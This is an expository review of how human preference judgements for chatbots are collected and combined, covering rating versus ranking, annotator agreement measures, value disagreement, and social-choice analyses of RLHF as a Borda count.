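The feedback format can change which response people seem to prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single chatbot responses and direct comparisons between two responses, with ties allowed. The paper calls these comparisons rankings. The preference implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparison about 60% of the time, for both people and AI judges. If all three outcomes (either response preferred, or a tie) were equally likely, random answers would disagree about two thirds of the time. Many of the disagreements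 involved ties, which are common with whole-number scores, so people reversed their preferences less than 60% of the time.

PRISM-X, which used finer scales and longer conversations, found more consistency. Participants rated each of four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones) was 0.57. Without ties, the two orders would disagree on about 1.3 of the six pairs. Since the same person's answers differed this much within minutes, a difference of about that size between two people's rankings needn't reflect different values.

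The study also shows that average scores can agree closely even when individual rankings differ. Kirk and colleagues fitted Plackett-Luce scores to people's rankings and to GPT-4o's attempts to reproduce them from the same transcripts. The two sets of scores for the four chatbots correlated at 0.99, although GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Models of whole rankings and models of favourites also led to essentially the same conclusions about which chatbots people liked. A developer who only wants to choose between four chatbots may therefore not need the Plackett-Luce assumptions to be exactly right. The study does not show that the same is true for someone trying to identify groups from individual rankings.

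### Pairs against ratings in 2026

Three studies from 2026 compared pairs with ratings, and they give mixed support to the common view that pairs are easier and more reliable.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. Each painting had five judges, who both scored it from 1 to 5 and compared it with others in its category. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But an expert gave each painting only one score per quality and compared it with others about 24 times, so mistakes could average out far more in the comparisons. The researchers report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they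 equalised the number of judgements. Turning comparisons into rankings also removed any circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), so W doesn't measure how consistent each expert's original choices were.

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. Agreement was 85% for pairs derived from ratings, 95% for comparisons across different images and 90% for comparisons of two captions for the same image. On a five-point scale, the captions differed by 2.57 points on average in the different-image task and 1.16 in the same-image task, so at least part of the difference in agreement between these two tasks came from easier questions. Each task had only ten questions. Comparisons were barely faster than ratings, at about 9.5 seconds against 10.2, because people had to read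 two captions instead of one.

In Bethi, Jhade and colleagues' *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. They rated each painting for both beauty and liking, which may account for some of the extra time. Agreement was higher with comparisons for some people and with ratings for others, and the correlation between raters was 30% lower with comparisons. The researchers removed two people who had given constant answers, leaving only five in the analysis.

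All three studies compared pairs with ratings, so they don't show how either format compares with ranking several items. The judgements were also quick and about pictures or single sentences, whereas long chatbot replies take more reading. Someone who ranks four replies reads four texts, while people who judge the six pairs separately read twelve in total.

### The comparison nobody has made

No one seems to have randomly assigned people either to rank several AI responses or to compare the same responses in pairs. The nearest studies each lack part of this design. Xu and colleagues varied the number of responses but simulated the annotators. PRISM-X used real people but compared rankings with ratings. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with "rankings" that were actually pair comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for how their contractors would have judged the same pairs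 separately.

A good comparison would hold total working time constant, since rankings are attractive mainly because they produce more pairs per hour. It would also repeat some questions in both formats. If rankings changed the share of people who prefer F to N, the repeats would show whether people had become less consistent or had settled on a different preference.

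## Is annotators' disagreement about values?

One annotator may rank the religious reply (F) first and another may rank it last because they have different values, because they read the user's message differently, or because one of them dislikes long replies. Agreement statistics can show how far apart people's rankings are and whether people form opposed camps, but we need other evidence to find out what the camps disagree about.

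### Measuring the distance between rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same responses:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

With H as the list of helplines, the rankings F, N, S, H and N, F, S, H agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so their tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau is twice the rate of agreement on pairs, minus one, so 75% agreement gives a tau of 0.5.

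Kendall's W measures the agreement of a whole panel. With m annotators and n responses, we add up the ranks each response received (1 for first place, 2 for second, and so on). Q is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

W = 12Q / (m²(n³ − n))

If 50 annotators rank the replies F, N, S and another 50 rank them S, N, F, the ranks of each reply add up to 200. Q and W are then both 0, although every annotator agrees completely with 49 others. W is also close to 0 when a large panel ranks at random. The average W for m annotators ranking at random is 1/m, which is 0.01 for 100 annotators but 0.33 for three, so a moderate W from a small panel is weak evidence of agreement.

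To tell the camps from the random rankings, we can calculate tau for every two annotators and look at how the values are spread. With four responses, two annotators chosen from a large group would have these values of tau:

| Tau | Two equal, opposed camps | Random rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.33 | 0% | 21% |
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| −0.33 | 0% | 21% |
| −0.67 | 0% | 12.5% |
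| −1 | 50% | 4% |

A population in which everyone holds a firm opinion but every ranking is equally popular would also produce the last column. The only way to tell these people from people who rank at random is to ask them the same question more than once.

Average tau is 0 in both columns. In a large group, it equals the average squared majority margin, so we can calculate it from pair counts alone. We can also calculate W from pair counts, because a response's average rank depends only on how often each of the others is ranked above it. Calculating the spread of tau requires whole rankings, or at least several comparisons from each person.

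Real camps would be harder to see than the ones in the table. In PRISM-X, the tau between a person's ratings and their own ranking of the same four conversations averaged only 0.57. If members of two opposed camps were no more consistent than that, tau would average about 0.57 within a camp and −0.57 between camps, with a lot of scatter. Averaging tau over several prompts for each pair of annotators would reduce the scatter.

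### Agreement, diversity and polarisation

Researchers in computational social choice have tried to capture these patterns in single numbers. The most studied is the agreement index, the average size of the majority margin over all pairs of responses. The index is 0 both for a population split into two equal camps with opposite rankings and for one spread evenly over all rankings. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that low agreement is neither diversity nor polarisation, though some writers have read it as the first and others as the second.

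They propose two further indices, based on how well a few rankings can stand in for everyone's. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they disagree. Let κ₁ be the total distance from all the annotators to the best single compromise ranking. For κ₂, we may choose two rankings, and each annotator counts only the distance to the nearer one. κ₃ allows three rankings, and so on. Then

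polarisation = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (annotators × pairs)

diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + …) / (annotators × pairs)

Two opposed camps get the highest possible polarisation because one ranking fits them as badly as possible and two fit them perfectly. In a diverse population, even several rankings leave many people poorly represented. Here are the indices for three replies, including populations 1 and 2 from the earlier comparison:

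| Population | Agreement | Diversity | Polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same ranking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal, opposed camps | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All six rankings equally common | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Population 1 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Population 2 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The polarisation index is hard to interpret for rankings this short. An evenly spread population scores 0.56, only slightly less than population 1, in which 40 people rank the responses in exactly the opposite order to 35 others. An even spread scores 0.39 with four responses, and Faliszewski and colleagues give 0.23 for eight, so real camps are easier to distinguish from an even spread when rankings are longer.

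The polarisation index stays low when one camp is small, however long the rankings are. If 90% of people hold one ranking and 10% hold its reverse, polarisation is only 0.2. The index also measures only splits into exactly two camps. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) extends it to ballots on which voters approve as many options as they like, but leaves three or more camps to future work.

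Finding the best compromise rankings is very hard when there are many candidates, so Faliszewski and colleagues use approximations. But with four responses, a computer can try all 24 rankings and all 276 pairs of rankings.

### How much annotators agree

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would be a tau of about 0.45. A second set, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the preferences of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6%.

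This small gap shows that the reward model hadn't just learned the quirks of particular labellers, but the labellers may still have wanted different things. If half the labellers in every group preferred religious replies and half preferred secular ones, a model trained on four groups would predict the fifth about as well as it predicted the first four.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) also used human rankings, and published its dataset so that people outside the large companies could study alignment. The dataset was less useful for studying values across populations, because its annotators weren't a representative sample.

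Agreement depends heavily on which responses people compare. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the study's own researchers agreed about which of two summaries was better about 65% of the time when both came from the same model with a lot of randomness, and about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have come from things one person had missed or weighed differently, although they may also have deferred to one another.

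Agreement varies widely across recent studies that used rankings. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), five people ranked the output of eleven language models on email threads from mental-health services. Tau between pairs of people ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, so no two had broadly opposite preferences, but they could still have disagreed sharply about a few threads.

In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three annotators ranked three explanations in each of 104 tasks. Two of them had a tau of 0.42, but tau for all three was 0.167. If that is an average, the third annotator's tau with each of the other two averaged only about 0.04. The study attributes the low agreement to personal preferences. Carelessness by the third annotator could also explain a value so close to zero, whereas opposite preferences should have made it clearly negative.

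In *DREAM* (2026), annotators ranked three methods of writing protocols for evaluating research reports. W was 0.86 for how sound the protocols were but only 0.58 for relevance and for clarity. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to two of the methods, which relied on the same model and produced similar protocols, and say that annotators consistently distinguished the third. But if everyone had ranked the third method first and split evenly over the other two, W would still have been 0.75. So for relevance and clarity, some annotators must have disagreed about the third method as well.

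### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the closest look at why annotators disagree. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been published only in combined form. They call a pair of responses "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better, not counting pairs that received only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

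Error could account for some of these disagreements, because MultiPref had four annotators per pair. If all four had the same preference but each independently reported the wrong one 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would still contain a disagreement. Clear conflicts, where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, were less common, occurring in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

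The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
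| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Disagreements about refusals are the most likely to involve values, since people who disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet may have different moral views. Disagreements about refusals were fairly common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, so the share of disagreement that concerns values seems to depend a lot on the prompts.

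Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair in which one response is much longer, a researcher will probably attribute the disagreement to length. The three researchers who checked the categories also agreed only moderately about which causes applied (kappa just under 0.6).

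The errors in the table's last row are mistakes in the AI's response, which one annotator may have missed or minded less than another. The table has no row for annotators' own mistakes, such as misreading an instruction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) distinguishes these annotation errors from legitimate variation between people. It cites the same study as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were pure annotation errors, but the table doesn't count those. The paper mainly recommends that datasets publish each annotator's judgements, which would at least let other researchers look for annotation errors.

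### Candidate sets that contain no disagreement about values

Annotators can't show that they disagree about values if every response reflects the same ones. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. They recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and showed each person 20 of 60 everyday prompts.

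Each prompt came with four responses. Three were hand-picked, with two at opposite ends of a dimension of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. Most prompts used one of two dimensions from work by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

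A participant's score on a dimension was the average of her choices, counting 0 for a traditional response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular one (and likewise for survival and self-expression). Scores varied widely within every country but had a single peak near the middle rather than one at each end, so people looked diverse but not polarised on these questions.

Some of this variation must be chance. If a participant saw about seven prompts on a dimension and chose at random among the three hand-picked responses, her score would still fall outside 0.35 to 0.65 about a third of the time. Researchers could measure the stable part of the variation by scoring each person separately on two halves of the prompts and checking how closely the two scores matched.

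The survey team then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to score each answer. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. This is the basis for the researchers' claim that the models match 41% of human preferences, but the other 59% of participants wouldn't necessarily reject the models' answers. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers leaned towards traditional and survival values.

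This matters for annotation because developers usually make a candidate set by sampling a model several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses made this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival one. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably raise these shares. Asking one model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values" raised them to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival ones.

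Ranking more responses is a poor substitute for this instruction. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional response, each response has about a 4% chance of being one. A set of nine separately sampled responses, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, would then contain one 31% of the time. Annotators would have to rank 23 to match the 60% achieved with the instruction and four responses. They would need more if traditional responses are concentrated in a few prompts, which seems likely.

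Using many different models didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues took the replies in PRISM, which came from 21 models, and had GPT-4o pick whichever better reflected a given value. Chatbots trained on these choices by standard fine-tuning methods beat the original model at reflecting that value only about as often as chance. Chatbots trained on deliberately varied responses that one model wrote to the same prompts won 70% to 90% of the time. Since GPT-4o made all the choices, this shows that varied responses make values learnable when the judge always follows those values, which people don't do.

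Deliberately varied responses show what people choose when values are at stake, but not how often values matter in ordinary conversations. A company that measured disagreement only on sets of such responses would overestimate how often its users are divided. The published dataset partly solves this, because each first set contains three varied responses and one ordinary one.

### What a person's group predicts

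If disagreement comes from values, we might expect people's religion, politics or country to predict it. In PRISM, characteristics such as age, gender and region of birth helped predict what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between identity and topic, and 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Two groups may therefore rate a chatbot differently because they asked it about different things, which makes differences in ratings harder to interpret.

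Different kinds of people did raise the same popular topics. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. But the people were judging different replies, which may explain some of the difference.

The ranking of the 21 models also changed with the participants' region. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. But the order of the top ten models also varied between random samples of 100 people, so many of the regional changes could be due to chance. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it would appear with three others. Differences in values, differences in taste or a lot of noise would each explain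 that.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of different prompts by using one pool of 1,761 prompts and responses about gender for everyone. Their 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rated responses on five-point scales. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Percentages from the kind of model they used normally refer to odds, and an 18% reduction in the odds would turn a 50% chance of a high toxicity rating into 45%.

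These differences are real but small compared with the disagreement within each group. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, and 0.33 among conservatives. If gender or politics explained most of the disagreement, people within a group would have agreed much more.

Countries are easier to tell apart when researchers ask about values directly. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from a survey of values in 92 countries and could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Small differences on many questions can add up to this accuracy, so the countries need not differ much on any one question.

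PLURAL contains about 500,000 preferences between AI responses, all generated by language models rather than annotators. The models turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A respondent's country could still be predicted from these examples 78.0% of the time, but some of that accuracy may come from the models also having seen each respondent's demographic profile when they wrote the examples. The dataset may be useful for training chatbots, but it can't show whether people would rank responses in line with their survey answers.

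Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested something close to this with real people. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each completed a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, then chose realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each and wrote a response. Their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

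One reason is that priorities depend on the subject. Participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction when the subject was law and social justice, but favored self-direction when it was personal life choices. Another reason may be measurement error, because a language model translated the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories.

Differences between demographic groups within a culture were also nearly as large as those between cultures (0.306 against 0.354). Small groups have noisier averages, which inflates the 0.306, but a single national profile would still miss a good deal of the variation within a culture.

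Even knowing an individual's past ratings may not help much. PRISM-X compared a chatbot adapted to each participant's own earlier ratings with one trained on everyone's ratings. Participants saw one reply from each of four chatbots and chose the personalised one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. After longer conversations, Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people ranked each first, and the two chatbots' ratings differed by only 1.5 points out of 100.

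Perhaps most people want much the same from a chatbot, or perhaps the personalised chatbot had little to learn from. The median PRISM participant had provided only 19 comparisons, and the replies they compared probably differed little in values. Style also mattered in the experiment, where every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57.

### Telling fact, taste and value apart

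Suppose two annotators disagree about H, the list of helplines. If one of them thinks that a number on it no longer works, they disagree about a fact. If one finds lists cold, that is a matter of taste. If one thinks a chatbot should send grieving people to other humans rather than comfort them itself, the disagreement is about values. All three could produce the same two rankings, so a researcher needs to ask for more:

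| Evidence | Fact | Taste | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After checking and discussing the facts, they | mostly agree | still disagree | still disagree |
| They object to other users getting the reply | yes, if they think it false | rarely | often |
| The preference carries over to | prompts that turn on the same fact | prompts on most subjects | prompts that raise the same issue |

The second row relies on the difference between what people want for themselves and what they think ought to happen. PLURAL uses a similar distinction to select survey questions. It keeps 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and drops 18 about personal habits or about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair.

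Written explanations are the most direct evidence, but people don't always mention the values behind their choices. Yao and colleagues had a language model classify the feedback that PRISM participants wrote after conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of it mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share mentioning values also didn't rise steadily as the values expressed in the chosen and rejected replies grew further apart. It was 5.7% for the most similar quarter of pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle two, and 10.4% for the least similar.

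Yao and colleagues conclude that preferences are mostly about general quality. The figures do suggest that people rarely think of values first. But PRISM asked for feedback on the whole conversation, not for the reason behind a particular choice. A devout participant may well also call a reply "helpful" because it respected her faith.

People can also agree for different reasons. Two participants in Re3Culture both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore stressed accuracy, and the one from China stressed public order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic, but their agreement about misinformation wouldn't reveal that.

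Value questionnaires are weaker evidence because they poorly predicted people's priorities in particular situations. A match between an annotator's answers and her rankings across many prompts supports the view that values are involved. A mismatch is little evidence against it, because she may apply the same values differently depending on the subject.

Preferences that stay stable over time aren't noise, but they may still be tastes rather than values. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that a description they had written two years earlier of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. That is impressive, even allowing for people's reluctance to disown their own words and the 47% who edited the text when offered the chance. But many of the descriptions concerned things like professionalism, and someone can prefer short, formal answers for years purely as a matter of taste.

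Changing the responses can separate the two. Suppose every prompt comes with four replies: a short and a long religious one, and a short and a long secular one. Two annotators who both like short replies and religious ones would then differ as follows:

| What matters more to the annotator | First | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | Short religious | Long religious | Short secular | Long secular |
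| Length | Short religious | Short secular | Long religious | Long secular |

The annotators have the same favourite, so asking only for a favourite would miss the difference between them. Their full rankings show it, but so would a single comparison between the long religious reply and the short secular one. If the first annotator ranks religious replies above secular ones, whatever their length, across a dozen prompts about grief, marriage and raising children, length can't explain her choices. She might just enjoy religious language, though, so it would be worth asking whether she thinks other people should get the same replies.

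## What is lost when one score is fitted to everyone's judgements?

Most developers combine annotators' judgements into one score per response, whatever the annotators disagree about. This is a form of voting, and the result can depend on the voting rule. In population 1, 100 people rank a religious reply (F), a neutral reply (N) and a secular reply (S). From best to worst, 40 of them rank the replies F, N, S; 35 rank them S, N, F; and 25 rank them N, S, F.

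### Each reply can win

If we count only first choices, F wins with 40 votes, against 35 for S and 25 for N. Instant runoff removes the reply with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. Here it removes N and transfers its 25 votes to S, which then beats F by 60 to 40.

N wins under the Borda count (one point for each reply ranked below it), with 125 points against 95 for S and 80 for F. N is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the other replies in a head-to-head majority vote.

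A company could also offer users two replies to choose from and select the two by single transferable vote. Any reply with more than a third of the first-choice votes is then guaranteed a place, so F and S take both places ahead of the compromise between them.

Population 2 has the same pair counts as population 1, but N is the favourite of 60 people and F of only five:

| Rule | Winner in population 1 | Winner in population 2 |
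| --- | --- | --- |
| Most first choices | F | N |
| Instant runoff | S | N |
| Borda count | N | N |
| Majority in every pair | N | N |
| Single transferable vote, two places | F and S | N and S |

The Borda count and pairwise majorities give the same winner in both populations because they use only pair counts. Any such rule must give the same result for both populations, however much their favourites differ.

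In *Condorcet Social Choice Functions* (1977), Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules into three classes by the information they need:

| Class | What the rule needs | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Which response wins each majority vote | Copeland's rule, which counts how many others each response beats |
| C2 | The pair counts | Borda count |
| C3 | More than the pair counts | Most first choices, instant runoff, single transferable vote |

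A developer who collects only anonymous pair comparisons has therefore ruled out every C3 rule before anyone has discussed which rule is fairest.

### Why standard training is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry score per response to a mixed group's judgements ranks the responses by Borda count. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that scores can take any value.

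Training adjusts the scores until no small change would reduce the loss. Raising A's score reduces the loss if A wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowering it reduces the loss if A wins less often. So at the best fit, A's predicted win rates against the other responses must add up to the same total as its actual win rates.

If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B of beating each of the other responses, and a better than even chance of beating B itself. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's. Since the predicted totals match the actual ones, A's actual total, which is its Borda count, is also higher.

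For populations 1 and 2, the best-fitting scores are 0.454 for N, 0.301 for S and 0.245 for F:

| Pair | Actual share | Share the model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N over S | 65% | 60.1% |
| S over F | 60% | 55.1% |
| N over F | 60% | 64.9% |

Every prediction is off by about five points, but N's two win rates add up to 125% in both columns, and the totals for S and F are also the same in both.

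Developers rarely choose the Borda count on purpose. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences can amount to using it even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine those preferences.

### Popular is not the same as best on average

A response's Borda count depends on how many responses each person ranks below it, but not on how much better they think it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. If including this information makes a response one point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%, the response's average value rises by 3.2 points. But it would lose 80% of its comparisons with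 the same response without the information, so training would teach the chatbot to leave the information out.

If annotators could report these values directly, fitting scores to the reports by least squares would recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover even the order of the averages from anonymous comparisons. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

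Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the Borda count picks the response with the *lowest* average value. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths, and each group follows a Bradley-Terry model:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
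| Value to group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Group 3's slight preference for medium summaries counts for nearly as much as the strong preferences of the other two groups. But medium summaries lead by so little that a developer would need around 100,000 comparisons of each pair to distinguish the lead from chance. A chatbot trained on such similar scores would hardly favour medium summaries. The Pell Grant example is more worrying because its margin is large.

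The result can also depend on which responses the developer samples. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. More data would not prevent this, because a response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals using answers to a Pew survey question about electric cars, although they had to infer the strength of people's preferences from how many chose each answer.

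Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when one score has to cover two standards. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers then tried the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
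| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and the researchers judged responses by the bottom of that range. This penalises responses that do well by one standard and badly by the other. But the model still learns from anonymous pairs, so with unlimited data it would fit populations 1 and 2 identically.

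### Unanimous and majority preferences

Suppose 60 people rank the replies F, N, S and 40 rank them N, S, F. A majority prefers F to both other replies. But F gets 120 Borda points and N gets 140, so standard training would score N highest.

The Borda count does at least respect unanimous preferences. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that even this can fail when scores depend on features of the responses. In their setting, every person ranks all the responses using her own weights for the features, and the developer has to find a single set of weights for everybody. They test two requirements, or axioms:

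- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the final ranking should too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, that should be the final ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model fails both, as does a wide family of similar methods. We can see why in a simplified version of their proof. Suppose replies differ in religiousness and warmth. Sixty people give religiousness a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, while the other 40 give religiousness a weight of −1 and don't care about warmth:

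| Reply | Religiousness | Warmth | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, the 60 because it is slightly warmer and the 40 because it is slightly less religious. But the weights also have to fit the comparisons with A and B, where the responses differ far more. If everyone ranks all four responses and the developer uses every pair, the best-fitting weights are about 0.19 for religiousness and 0.13 for warmth. With these weights, D's lower religiousness outweighs its extra warmth, so D scores below C.

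The mistake would do little harm here, since C and D are almost identical. But the people in this example rank every response, so complete rankings don't prevent the mistake.

Ge and colleagues also considered training on the majority's choice in each pair. This satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that no rule relying only on those choices (a C1 rule) can guarantee Pareto optimality in their setting. Their solution, which starts from Copeland's rule, satisfies both axioms. It allows only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.

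In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF works well in practice despite failing such basic tests because developers usually collect only one judgement per pair. Each response then wins either 0% or 100% of the judgements in a pair, so its Borda count is the number of other responses it beats. If scores can take any value, standard training therefore always ranks the Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others, first when the data contain one. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

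However, the "majority" in each pair is then one person, so training can be consistent with the dataset without being consistent with the population. If a different member of population 1 judged each of the three pairs, N would win both of its comparisons only 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65). S would win both of its comparisons 21% of the time and F 16%, and the other 24% of datasets would contain a circle. If one person ranked all three replies, training would reproduce that person's ranking.

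The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts, so in effect it combines different people's judgements, and there are again pairs where the share of judgements favouring one response is between 0% and 100%.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency they found is largely a side effect of saving money. When several annotators judge each pair, they recommend training on the majority's choice instead of the individual judgements. If everyone ranks every response and scores can take any value, this makes training equivalent to Copeland's rule and satisfies both of the axioms above. The earlier impossibility result still applies when scores must depend on a fixed set of features. A 51% majority and a 99% majority also produce the same label, which removes most of the evidence of disagreement.

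### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive bounds on the loss from fitting one score to everyone's judgements. They assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are β(u(A) − u(B)). β sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. If someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 could lose half the achievable average utility.

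Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose one response is worth 1 to about 19% of people and nothing to the rest, while every other response is worth 0.1 to the remaining 81% and nothing to the 19%. When the first response is compared with any other, the minority nearly always picks it, and the majority picks it 39% of the time because its preference for the other response is weak. Overall, the choices split evenly. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly, so the first response can't be identified from the pair counts, even though its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other.

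Here are the worst cases when the developer is free to choose any response:

| Method | Worst-case distortion | With β = 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 |

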